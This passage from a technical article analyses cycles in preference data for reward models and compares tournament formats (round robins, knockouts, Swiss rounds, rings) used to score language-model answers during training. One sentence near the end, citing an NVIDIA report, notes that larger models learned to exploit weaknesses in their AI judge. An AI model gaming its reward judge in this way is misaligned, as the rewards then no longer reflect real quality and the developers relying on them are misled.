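The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.40 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.33 for B, close to the fitted rewards of 0.34, −0.07 and −0.27. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that the two agree more closely as the votes approach an even split. So, to a good approximation, fitting a reward model keeps the ranking part and discards the circulating part. In this example, that discards 62 per cent of the information, if we measure each part by the sum of its squared log-odds.

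The same work calculates that when votes are close to an even split, discarding the circulating part makes the loss for the best scores higher than the lowest possible loss by about one eighth of that part's average square. For the 100 annotators, this approximation gives 0.055, and the actual excess is 0.049.

Real data can contain much less circulation than this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* applied the method to 15,001 votes between 32 AI models on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. The circulating part was 4.2 per cent of the total. In simulations of voters who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, sampling noise alone produced 2.5 per cent on average and exceeded 3.5 per cent one time in twenty. A set of scores still describes the real votes well, although the excess over noise is statistically significant. The excess was no longer significant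 at the 5 per cent level when ties counted as half a win for each side.

The Arena figures don't show how much circulation to expect among answers to one prompt. Each result averages votes over many prompts, which can cancel cycles that run in opposite directions. More items also allow more circulation. With three answers, two numbers specify the ranking part and one specifies the circulating part. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so describing them takes 45 numbers, nine for the ranking part and 36 for the circulating part.

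Some recent models estimate a cyclic part alongside the usual scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents one, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, covered in a later section, does something similar for language models.

### When one network scores every answer

The calculations so far assume that each answer's score can change independently. In practice, one neural network computes the scores of all answers to all prompts, so a training step that changes one score also changes others. As a result, an answer's predicted number of wins may not match its observed number.

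The simplest case is a linear reward, which describes each answer by a list of features and adds them up with fixed weights. At the minimum of the loss, for each feature,

sum over all answers of feature × (observed wins − predicted wins) = 0

If the feature is length, for example, the model can predict too many wins for one long answer and too few for another, which may respond to a different prompt, as long as the errors balance in total.

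Sharing can also create a cycle where no single prompt has one. Suppose annotators prefer a detailed answer to a short one on a medical question, a short answer to a friendly one on a factual question, and a friendly answer to a detailed one on a personal question. Each prompt has only two answers, so none contains a cycle, and a network that takes the prompt into account can fit all three choices. If the network scores only style, the choices form a balanced cycle and the three styles get equal scores. Adding more medical questions would then give detailed answers the highest score.

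Sharing also weakens the argument for collecting one label per pair. Suppose a thousand prompts each have a detailed, a short and a friendly answer, with one label for each pair. If the network scores the styles the same way for every prompt, it effectively fits a thousand votes on each pair of styles, and the scores again follow the Borda order.

A shared score can even contradict a unanimous vote. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved this for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* and used a construction to explain why it happens. Their voters are written principles, each of which favours the answer that follows it better. The example below is based on their construction and gives helpfulness two votes and harmlessness one.

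| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| R | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| S | 1.9 | −2.8 |

All three votes prefer Q to P. On every other pair, the vote is 2–1 for the more helpful answer. A linear reward has only two weights, one for each quality, and the 2–1 votes practically determine both. To fit those votes, R must score about 0.5 more than P, and S about 0.9 more. This requires negative weights, about −0.7 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness, because R and S lose more harmlessness than they gain in helpfulness. Q is better than P on both qualities, so these weights give it a lower reward. This error adds almost nothing to the loss because P and Q are so similar.

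This example has no cycle, since the majorities rank the answers S, R, Q, P. The failure comes entirely from sharing the weights. If each answer had its own score, the Borda order would place Q above P, as it always does after a unanimous vote.

A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Polynomial rewards can also violate a consistent majority order. But each proof uses data chosen to make a reward model of a given size fail, so the results don't show how often large reward models make such mistakes on ordinary data.

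Majority labels help a linear reward model less than they help a model that scores each response independently. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, they let a linear model reproduce a consistent majority order if its features can express that order. But no linear method that uses only the majorities can guarantee that it will rank one response above another whenever everyone prefers it.

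Hollender and Kraiczy instead look at which comparisons the developer collects. Pairs that differ greatly, or in a common direction, have the most influence on the weights. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimous votes in an idealised setting where the differences between answers have the same length and point equally in all directions. Even then, the rewards can fail to follow a consistent majority order. This balanced setting is the neural-network version of the rule that everyone in a round robin plays everyone else. It is much harder to achieve than a full fixture list, because the comparisons have to be balanced across directions in the network's internal features.

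A network's features also determine which cycles can affect its scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the excess loss into a part caused by features too coarse to tell answers apart and a part caused by preferences that no score can fit. In the two-thirds cycle, suppose the features can't distinguish A from C. Against B, one of them wins two thirds of the votes and the other wins one third, so together they appear level with B and the cycle disappears. Finer features separate A from C and expose the cycle, but the best rewards for the three answers are still equal, so the total loss stays the same and moves from the first part to the second.

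Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features can't by itself worsen the best achievable fit, because finer features can reproduce any scores that coarser ones allow. An increase in the total must therefore come from some other restriction on the scores, from limited data or from imperfect training.

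## Removing cycles from preference data before training

A developer who doesn't want a cycle's outcome to depend on vote totals and sampling can remove the cycle before training. Most methods draw each judgment as an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one, so a cycle is a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The developer deletes or reverses as few arrows as possible to break every cycle, and the remaining arrows fit at least one ranking.

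### The ranking that overrules the fewest votes

Condorcet proposed deleting the weakest majorities one at a time until no cycle is left. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) uses an example with 25 voters and four options to show how this can go wrong.

| Majority | Votes |
|---|---|
| Y over Z | 18–7 |
| W over Z | 17–8 |
| X over Y | 16–9 |
| W over Y | 15–10 |
| Z over X | 14–11 |
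| X over W | 13–12 |

Every cycle in these results includes Z over X, so deleting that majority removes them all. But Condorcet's recipe first deletes the closest vote, X over W, and then has to delete Z over X as well. The first deletion is unnecessary, and the remaining arrows no longer show whether W or X is better.

The Kemeny ranking avoids this. It is the order that contradicts the fewest individual votes, which is equivalent to minimizing the total margin of the majorities it overrules. Here the ranking is X, W, Y, Z, which agrees with 90 of the 150 votes, while W, X, Y, Z agrees with 89.

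For the 100 annotators in the first section, there are only six orders to check.

| Order | Votes contradicted, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 115 |
| C, A, B | 125 |
| A, C, B | 135 |
| B, C, A | 165 |
| B, A, C | 175 |
| C, B, A | 185 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts the 55–45 majority for C over A. The Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers A, C, B.

Overruling the closest vote in a cycle of three always puts that vote's loser first and its winner last, so a small change in the votes can change the ranking a lot. If six of the annotators who preferred B to C had chosen C instead, B's majority over C would have been 54–46, the closest of the three. The Kemeny ranking would then have been C, A, B, with C first instead of last.

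Deleting a comparison also changes what a reward model predicts for that pair. Without the votes between A and C, the Bradley–Terry scores would give A an 86 per cent chance of beating C, as calculated in the first section, even though A lost that vote.

Checking every order soon becomes impractical. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and 20 answers have more than two billion billion. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Computer scientists proved this in 2001 for any even number of voters from four up, and *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) extended the result to seven voters or more. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) proved it for three voters, the smallest open case. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that the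 problem stays hard even when every pair splits the three voters 2–1.

This matters little for a handful of answers, because a computer can try every order. For larger sets, Singh and de Raaij note that standard optimisation software can often solve problems with thousands of variables. Fifty answers would need 2,450 variables, one for each ordered pair.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove cycles from an AI judge's verdicts during reinforcement learning. Their four-step method, Topological Consensus Rewards, doesn't train a separate reward model.

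1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow, and a tie adds none.
2. A program puts the answers in order. It moves any answer with no losses to the front and any answer with no wins to the back. If there are none of either, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses as the next best. It then repeats the process with the answers that are left.
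3. The program deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows, rescaled within the group.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Every answer has at least one win and one loss, and A and B each have one more win than losses. If the program takes A first, it orders the answers A, B, C, D and deletes only D's win over A.

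| Answer | Wins minus losses, before | Wins minus losses, after |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

If the program takes B first, it gives B the highest reward and has to delete two arrows instead of one. Such a tie arises in every group of four answers that contains a cycle, unless the judge calls some pair a draw. In a cycle of three, each answer has one win and one loss, and the judge's verdicts don't show by how much each answer won. The program's arbitrary choice therefore decides which answer gets +1, which gets 0 and which gets −1, and the language model learns from those rewards. Rewarding each answer by its win rate would have given all three the same reward.

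Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real users, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained the model five times with each method, using different random seeds, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard score, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
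| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles broken at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

HodgeRank uses the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition from the previous section. The new method scores 0.4 points higher than HodgeRank, which is well within the noise. It scores 1.3 points higher than win rate, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.5.

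The gap between HodgeRank and win rate also suggests how noisy these scores are. If the judge declares no ties, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so the two methods should give identical rewards after rescaling. Their results differ by 0.9 points, and ties in a small share of pairs seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried reversing arrows instead of deleting them, which scored 51.0 ± 1.0. They take this as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken beliefs, but the difference is again too small to show that.

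Some of the other results are stronger. The method beat win rate with each of four judge prompts, by an average of 1.2 points, which is three to four times the standard error. On WritingBench, a test of writing, it scored 8.56 against 8.44 for win rate, a gap larger than the noise, but with the smaller Qwen3-8B it scored slightly lower, 8.37 against 8.39. Deleting arrows therefore probably works a little better than using raw win rates, but there is little evidence that it works better than HodgeRank, which averages over the cycles without deleting anything.

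### Filtering the data that trains AI judges

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea one stage earlier, to the examples used to train a judge model. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of answers from 14 AI models to the same questions. It compared each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

ELSPR first finds each group of answers linked by cycles, meaning that a path of arrows runs from any answer to any other. It ranks the answers within each group by their number of wins and treats answers with equal wins as tied. It then keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking, which left 81 per cent of the original data.

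ELSPR usually removes more verdicts than it needs to break the cycles. In an example from Yu and colleagues, B beats A and D, D beats A and C, A beats C, and C beats B. Deleting only C's win over B would break every cycle. ELSPR also discards B's win over D and A's win over C, because the answers in each of those pairs have the same number of wins. In a cycle of three, every answer has one win, so ELSPR discards all three verdicts, whereas Topological Consensus Rewards keeps two. ELSPR loses more data but doesn't choose arbitrarily which verdict to drop.

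Yu and colleagues measured consistency by the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group. Filtering the training data reduced that share from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent. The measure also counts answers linked by a mixture of wins and ties, so it isn't comparable with the cycle rates given earlier for other judges.

The judge's agreement with human choices rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and Yu and colleagues give no error bars. They had chosen the teacher using 2,500 human judgments, and it agreed with 68.9 per cent of them. The standard error of the agreement rate in a sample that size is about 0.9 points. The filter clearly made the judge more consistent, but the results don't establish that it made the judge more accurate.

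### When a cycle is a mistake

The main argument for deleting arrows assumes that the answers have a true order and that each judgment is right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, attributes to Condorcet a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking under such assumptions, and that rule gives the Kemeny ranking. If an order agrees with m judgments and disagrees with d, the probability of the data under that order is proportional to

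pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵈ

The data are most probable under the order that agrees with the most judgments. If p is 60 per cent, each extra vote that an order agrees with makes the data 1.5 times as probable. For the 100 annotators, A, B, C agrees with ten more votes than C, A, B, so it makes their votes 58 times as probable. It makes them about 3,300 times as probable as the Bradley–Terry order does.

These ratios only compare the orders with one another and don't show whether any of them fits the data well. If A, B, C were the true order and each judgment were right 60 per cent of the time, about 60 of the 100 annotators should have preferred A to C. The chance of 45 or fewer doing so is about 0.2 per cent, so even A, B, C, the best of the six orders, explains the data poorly.

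Independent errors should also largely cancel out when many people vote. If each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better response in a pair, the majority votes of 101 annotators form a cycle among three responses only about 2 per cent of the time. A cycle that persists among many annotators is therefore evidence against the assumptions that would justify deleting it.

Even if the assumptions hold, the most likely ranking may not start with the answer most likely to be best. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, by Elkind and Shah, explains that the option most likely to be best comes first in a Kemeny ranking when errors are rare, but has the highest Borda score when judgments are nearly random. In the 25-voter example, X comes first in the Kemeny ranking, but W has the higher Borda score, with 44 votes in total to X's 40. Adding up the probabilities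 of all the orders that start with each option shows that W is more likely to be the best if voters are right less than about 56 per cent of the time, and X if they are right more often. For the 100 annotators, both rules put A first and differ only over B and C.

Larger groups make mistakes easier to find because one wrong arrow can belong to many cycles. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers the worst of ten answers to the best. Each of the eight answers in between forms a cycle with those two if the judge compares it correctly with both. Liu, Zhang and colleagues simulated groups of eight to twelve answers with independent errors and found that 85 per cent of the arrows their program deleted were mistakes, compared with 20 per cent of all arrows. In a group of three, a cycle includes all three arrows, so it doesn't show which are wrong. If judgments are wrong 10 per cent of the time, deleting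 one arrow from such a cycle at random removes a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

Questions with checkable answers test cycle removal more directly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had Qwen2-72B write ten answers per question and three smaller models compare them. They weighted each arrow by the sum of the three judges' preferences, deleted a set of arrows with a low total weight to remove the cycles, and chose the top answer. Deletion raised the average score over five benchmarks from 54.9 to 56.1. The score rose from 74.3 to 75.6 per cent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and from 69.3 to 70.7 per cent on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

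The gains are small and have no error bars, but the score rose on all five benchmarks, both for the combined judges and for each of four judges used alone. Hu and colleagues rank an answer by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins. All the answers in a cycle have the same count, so they are ordered alphabetically. If the version without deletion used the same ranking step, part of the gain may only show that deleting light arrows works better than alphabetical order.

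### When a cycle is a disagreement

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a three-person version of Condorcet's paradox in which every majority is 2–1. Because the margins are equal, there are three Kemeny rankings, and each is one person's own ranking. Nobody made a mistake, so choosing one of these rankings adopts one person's preferences in full without correcting any error.

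Unequal margins determine which ranking wins, but that ranking can still be just one group's order. For the 100 annotators, the Kemeny ranking is the order held by the largest group, the 40 who ranked the answers A, B, C. It puts C last, although C beat A in the vote and was the favourite of the 35 who ranked the answers C, A, B. A developer might have good reasons to side with the largest group, but the argument about errors doesn't justify doing so.

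Elkind and Shah also allow the true comparisons themselves to form a cycle, as they can when several qualities matter. The best option is then the true Condorcet winner, if there is one. Under this model, when errors are rare, the option most likely to be best is the one with the smallest total losing margin. For the 100 annotators, that is again A, which lost only to C, by ten votes. This makes A the answer most likely to be unbeaten, but it doesn't show that an unbeaten answer exists.

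Whether deletion makes sense therefore depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks when Constantinople fell, and three answers give 1453, 1456 and 1543. The first is correct and the second is closer than the third, so a cycle means that someone made a mistake. Deleting the weakest majority is a reasonable repair, although looking up the date would be better. If the user asks for a wedding toast, and one answer is funny, one is moving and one is brief, a cycle may accurately record how people's tastes differ, in which case deleting a majority makes the record less accurate.

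Even on factual prompts, removing cycles can't correct a shared mistake that creates no cycle, such as a common belief that Constantinople fell in 1456. Error rates also differ between prompts. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that annotators tend to agree when an answer plainly violates a clear instruction, whereas many standard methods for correcting noise assume the same error rate everywhere.

Some developers remove pairs of answers on which annotators disagree before any cycle can appear. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare most pairs. They excluded 10 per cent of the pairs because even the three most similar ratings were too far apart, and another 22 per cent because the average rating was close to zero. These data couldn't contain a cycle because each prompt had only two answers. With three answers per prompt, excluding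 near-zero averages would tend to delete the closest votes, much as the Kemeny ranking does in a cycle of three.

### Adding information instead of deleting it

Sports organisers break a cycle of results using information beyond wins and losses, such as goals. A developer can do the same with preference data by asking annotators how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose an annotator finds A much better than B, B better than C, and C slightly better than A. The natural choice is to overrule the slight preference for C over A, which the developer couldn't have identified as the weakest from wins and losses alone.

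Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected such ratings, from "slightly better" to "much better", and tested two ways of using them. In the first, they multiplied each comparison's loss by one, two or three depending on the strength of the preference, which raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. In the second, they required a larger gap between the answers' scores for stronger preferences, which didn't improve on ordinary training. These results have no error bars, and they don't show how well strength ratings would break a cycle, because each prompt had only two answers. Annotators also agreed only moderately on the ratings, scoring 0.49 where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so adding up ratings from different people is less reliable than adding up goals.

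Asking more annotators measures the same preferences more precisely, but if groups of annotators disagree, it only gives a better estimate of each group's size. Having the same people judge all three pairs in a cycle, and recording who made each judgment, can be more informative than collecting extra votes because it shows whether each person's choices are consistent.

Developers can also use a few carefully checked labels to correct a reward model trained on a larger noisy set, as *CleanRM* does. These labels add new evidence when experts can establish the right answer, as with a date or a calculation, but for the wedding toast they might only record an expert's taste.

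Written criteria instead change the question that annotators or AI judges answer. The prompt that gave Liu, Zhang and colleagues' judge its highest accuracy listed five criteria with weights, from 30 per cent for factual accuracy down to 10 per cent for handling ambiguity. If the judge had given each answer a fixed score on each criterion and added up the weighted scores, it could never have produced a cycle. It produced cycles in 6.7 per cent of groups, so it can't have followed that procedure every time.

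A developer can make sure the weights are applied by collecting a separate rating of each answer on each quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* created artificial cycles from answers that UltraFeedback rates on four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, by comparing each pair of answers on a different quality. The winners alone form a cycle, but the separate ratings show which qualities each answer is stronger on.

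The ratings add new evidence, but the result also depends on how the developer weights the criteria. In the earlier example, the answers ranked A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity, and C, A, B for tone. Suppose each answer gets two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If accuracy counts for 50 per cent, clarity for 30 and tone for 20, A wins with 1.2 points to B's 1.1. If accuracy and clarity count for 40 per cent each and tone for 20, B wins with 1.2 points to A's 1.0. The ratings give no reason to prefer either set of weights, so the developer has to choose, preferably before seeing which answer each set favours.

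## Sports formats used to score answers during training

Some developers skip the separate reward model and have a judge compare a language model's answers during training. Topological Consensus Rewards, described in the previous section, does this by comparing every pair. Since late 2025, other researchers have tried knockouts, Swiss rounds and rings, mostly because these need fewer comparisons.

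The language model first writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen. The judge compares some or all of them, and a program turns the standings into rewards. It then measures each reward against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

During training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

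The judge is usually an AI model, so human preferences influence the rewards only indirectly. NVIDIA trained the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) largely on human comparisons of AI answers. Other developers give a general-purpose language model a list of written criteria to judge by.

### The five formats in ArenaRL

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. It used tournaments because an AI judge that scores answers one at a time tends to give good answers almost the same score, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores for one answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Dividing the scores by their small standard deviation then magnifies this noise.

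Their judge, Qwen3-Max, sees two answers at a time and gives each a score. It judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the pairs:

- In a round robin, every answer meets every other, and the program ranks them by share of wins.
- In anchor ranking, one answer is the anchor, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable next word. Every other answer meets only the anchor, and the program ranks all of them by the judge's scores.
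- In seeded single elimination, the anchor ranking determines the draw for a knockout, so that the top seed meets the bottom seed first. Average scores separate answers that go out in the same round.
- In double elimination, the draw is random and an answer goes out after two defeats.
- In the Swiss system, answers with equal records meet for a fixed number of rounds. Buchholz scores, the total wins of an answer's opponents, break ties.

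The program gives the top answer a reward of 1 and the bottom answer 0, with the rest evenly spaced between them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with each format, using groups of eight answers, and tested each model on 250 travel requests. The last column below shows how often two AI judges preferred the model's plan to one from a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

| Format | Comparisons, 8 answers | Comparisons, 16 answers | Win rate after training with groups of 8 |
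|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |

The model's win rate before this training was 16.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination is nearly as accurate as a round robin with half the computation or less. But the table shows how well the trained models performed, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately each format ranked the answers. A win rate of about 30 per cent on 250 requests has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so most of the gaps between formats could be due to chance.

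Group size made a larger difference. With seeded single elimination, going from 8 to 16 answers raised the win rate from 32.5 to 41.8 per cent. Ordinary GRPO, in which the judge scored each answer separately, stayed at 16.4 per cent. Qwen3-Max, one of the two test judges, had also been the judge during training, so the models may have learned its preferences. The AI judges' verdicts matched human ones 73.9 per cent of the time.

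Zhang and colleagues call the round robin the "gold standard" for the other formats. This is reasonable if the answers have a true order, because more comparisons then reduce noise. If the results contain a cycle, the round robin itself needs a tiebreak. Without draws, eight answers can have eight different win totals only if one beats all the others, the next beats all but that one, and so on, so any cycle leaves at least two answers tied.

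Such ties are probably common. If 5 per cent of triples form cycles, a typical rate for the better AI judges in earlier sections, a group of eight contains 2.8 cycles on average and a group of sixteen contains 28. ArenaRL gives every answer a separate rank, so tied answers still get different rewards. If the program keeps tied answers in the order the model wrote them, three answers in a cycle get rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for reasons unrelated to quality. The judge's scores could serve as a tiebreak, like goal difference, but the round robin counts only wins.

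### A cycle in each format

Suppose a group has only three answers, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each answer's reward is its win rate. Every win rate is one half, which is also the group average, so all three advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This wastes the computing time used on the answers, but leaving the model unchanged is defensible if people really disagree about them.

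Most training groups contain an even number of answers, so the win rates can't all be equal unless the judge declares draws. Eight answers share 28 wins, so in the closest possible result, four of them have four wins and four have three. This result also has the most cycles, 20 of the 56 triples. The win rates are 57 and 43 per cent, but after division by the standard deviation the advantages are +1 and −1. The average size of an advantage is only 0.87 in a group with a perfectly clear ranking, so the near-tie gives a slightly stronger training signal.

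Knockouts and Swiss rounds always produce an order, but that order can depend on the draw. Suppose the group also contains a weak answer, D, which loses to the other three. In the table, A meets D in the first round of both knockouts and the Swiss tournament.

| Format | Results | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | All six pairs | A, B and C level, then D |
| Single elimination | A beats D, B beats C, A beats B | A, B, then C and D |
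| Double elimination | As above, then C beats D, B beats C again, A beats B again | A, B, C, D |
| Swiss, two rounds | A beats D, B beats C, A beats B, C beats D | A, B, C, D |
| Anchor ranking with A as anchor | A beats B and D, C beats A | C, A, then B and D |

A wins the single-elimination, double-elimination and Swiss tournaments without meeting C, the one answer that beats it. Double elimination doesn't bring A and C together, because C loses to B twice. In the Swiss tournament, B and C have one win each, and B places second on Buchholz score because it lost to the winner. Either B or C would have won all three tournaments if it had met D first.

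When the anchor is one of the answers in the loop, the answer that beats it ranks first and the answer that loses to it ranks last. If A is the anchor, the order is C, A, B. Anchor B gives A, B, C, and anchor C gives B, C, A.

Seeding removes the randomness of the draw, but makes the result depend on the choice of anchor. If A is the anchor and D is the bottom seed, the seeds are C, A, B, D. C beats D, A beats B, and C beats A in the final. These results match the seeding, but B, which beats C, never meets it.

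A designer can also avoid naming a single winner. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) used a Swiss tournament with Buchholz tiebreaks to rank computer programs that set rewards for simulated agents. An AI model judged the programs from images of the agents' behaviour. The system kept a small pool of leading or nearly tied programs to guide the next round of changes, so it had less need to resolve a cycle among the leaders.

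### Repeated knockouts

Holding the knockout several times, with a new draw each time, reduces the effect of luck. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of eight research reports. Each report got a point for every round it won. After all the repeats, a program rescaled the points so that the best report got 1 and the worst got 0.

In the four-answer example, a single knockout gives A two points, B one, and C and D none, so C scores the same as D, which loses to every other answer. If each of the three possible draws occurs once, A, B and C get three points each. With more repeats, the rewards tend towards the three-way tie that a round robin produces. They can match it exactly only if the number of repeats is a multiple of three. With three repeats, the random draws are all different only 22 per cent of the time.

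Yang, Chen and colleagues tested knockouts between pairs and a version in which the judge picked two winners from each group of four. The table shows the models' scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after two passes through the training data.

| Repeats | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 50.3 |
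| 8 | 53.8 | 55.1 |

Using the win rate from all 28 pairs as the reward scored 50.6. The best knockout setting beat it by 4.5 points, but four of the ten settings scored below 50.6. Three repeats did worst in both columns, although three repeats with pairs had been the best setting after the first pass. This pattern has no obvious explanation, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Picking the best of ten settings after seeing the scores therefore probably exaggerates the method's advantage. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged answers in both training and testing.

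The amount of judging a knockout saves depends on the group size and the number of runs. A knockout between pairs takes seven comparisons, so four runs take as many as the round robin and eight take twice as many. With groups of four, each run takes three calls to the judge, or 24 for eight runs, but the judge has to read four reports in each call.

### Tournaments for answers that are all right or all wrong

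In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer. But if the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds a tournament only in these groups, which made up a little under half of all groups. A judge compares the reasoning behind each answer, favouring complete arguments over lucky guesses.

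The first version compares every pair of answers in a round robin and uses win rates as rewards, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. The second version starts comparing answers before all of them are finished. It compares each new answer with the current best, worst and median, so eight answers need at most 18 comparisons. A program then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results.

| Training method | Average score on six tests |
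|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 46.3 |
| Round robin in every group | 51.6 |
| Round robin in tied groups only | 53.5 |
| Best, worst and median opponents, tied groups only | 53.9 |

Zhou and colleagues label the second row ArenaRL, although Zhang and colleagues chose seeded single elimination for their main experiments. Scoring answers separately in the tied groups, instead of running a tournament, gave 51.3. The two tournament versions scored too closely to tell apart, so the one that needs less computation seems to lose little. Both shortened each training step by 27 to 41 per cent because the system no longer discarded the tied groups and wrote replacement answers.

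A cycle can undo part of this gain. Answers in a balanced loop have equal win rates, so the round robin may leave them tied, as the answer check did. The version with fewer comparisons compares the first four answers with one another, but compares later answers with only some of the others. The order in which the answers finish determines which pairs it skips. If it never compares A and C, the fitted scores rank A first, B second and C third, as they did when an earlier section left out that pair.

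Zhou and colleagues judge each pair once, in a random order, whereas Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders. The random order keeps the judge's position bias from consistently favoring any answer over many groups, but the bias can still produce a loop in a single group.

### NVIDIA's changes of format

NVIDIA has used at least three formats in its Nemotron models.

| Model | Each answer meets | Comparisons | Stated reason |
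|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | Its two neighbours in a ring | 16 for 16 answers | Cost |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, March 2026 | Every other answer | 120 for 16 answers | Quality of the training signal |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October 2026 | One fixed answer from another model | One per answer | None |

For Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first. NVIDIA calculated that comparing every pair would take too much computation, and noted that a ring still connects all the answers. The judge gives each answer in a pair a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and an answer's basic reward is its average score over its two comparisons. If the two scores in a pair are equal, a separate rating of which answer is better breaks the tie. For example, a slight preference changes 4–4 to 4.5–3.5.

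With three answers, a ring is a full round robin. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4–3, all three average 3.5 and their advantages are zero. If A beats B by 5–2 instead, A averages 4, C 3.5 and B 3, so the scores break the cycle, as goals scored can in football.

A ring of four or more answers can't reveal a loop of three, because no three answers are all compared with each other. The ring also makes an answer's results depend on its neighbours. If 16 answers with a clear order are placed in a ring at random, on average a third of them, about five, will be better than both neighbours. Wins alone can't separate these five, so the format relies on the judge giving an answer about the same score whichever answer it is compared with.

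In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring method but compared all pairs of answers to ensure high-quality training signals. The model scored 83.5 on a test of chat answers, against 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano, but much else in its training had also changed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra comparisons.

NVIDIA next built a larger judge because, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger language models had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the judge, especially a smaller or less capable one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from NVIDIA, describes the earlier approach as comparing the model's own answers "in a cyclical format", meaning the ring of comparisons, not cyclic preferences. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the judge instead compared every answer with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model. The reward also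 changed from an overall score to the average score on a list of criteria.

With a fixed outside opponent, the model's answers are never compared with each other, so they can't form a cycle in the data. The rewards still rank A, B and C, even if the judge would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. That ranking may change with the outside answer, just as AI judges' rankings of models changed with the baseline in an earlier section. An advantage over the ring is that all the answers to a prompt face the same opponent.

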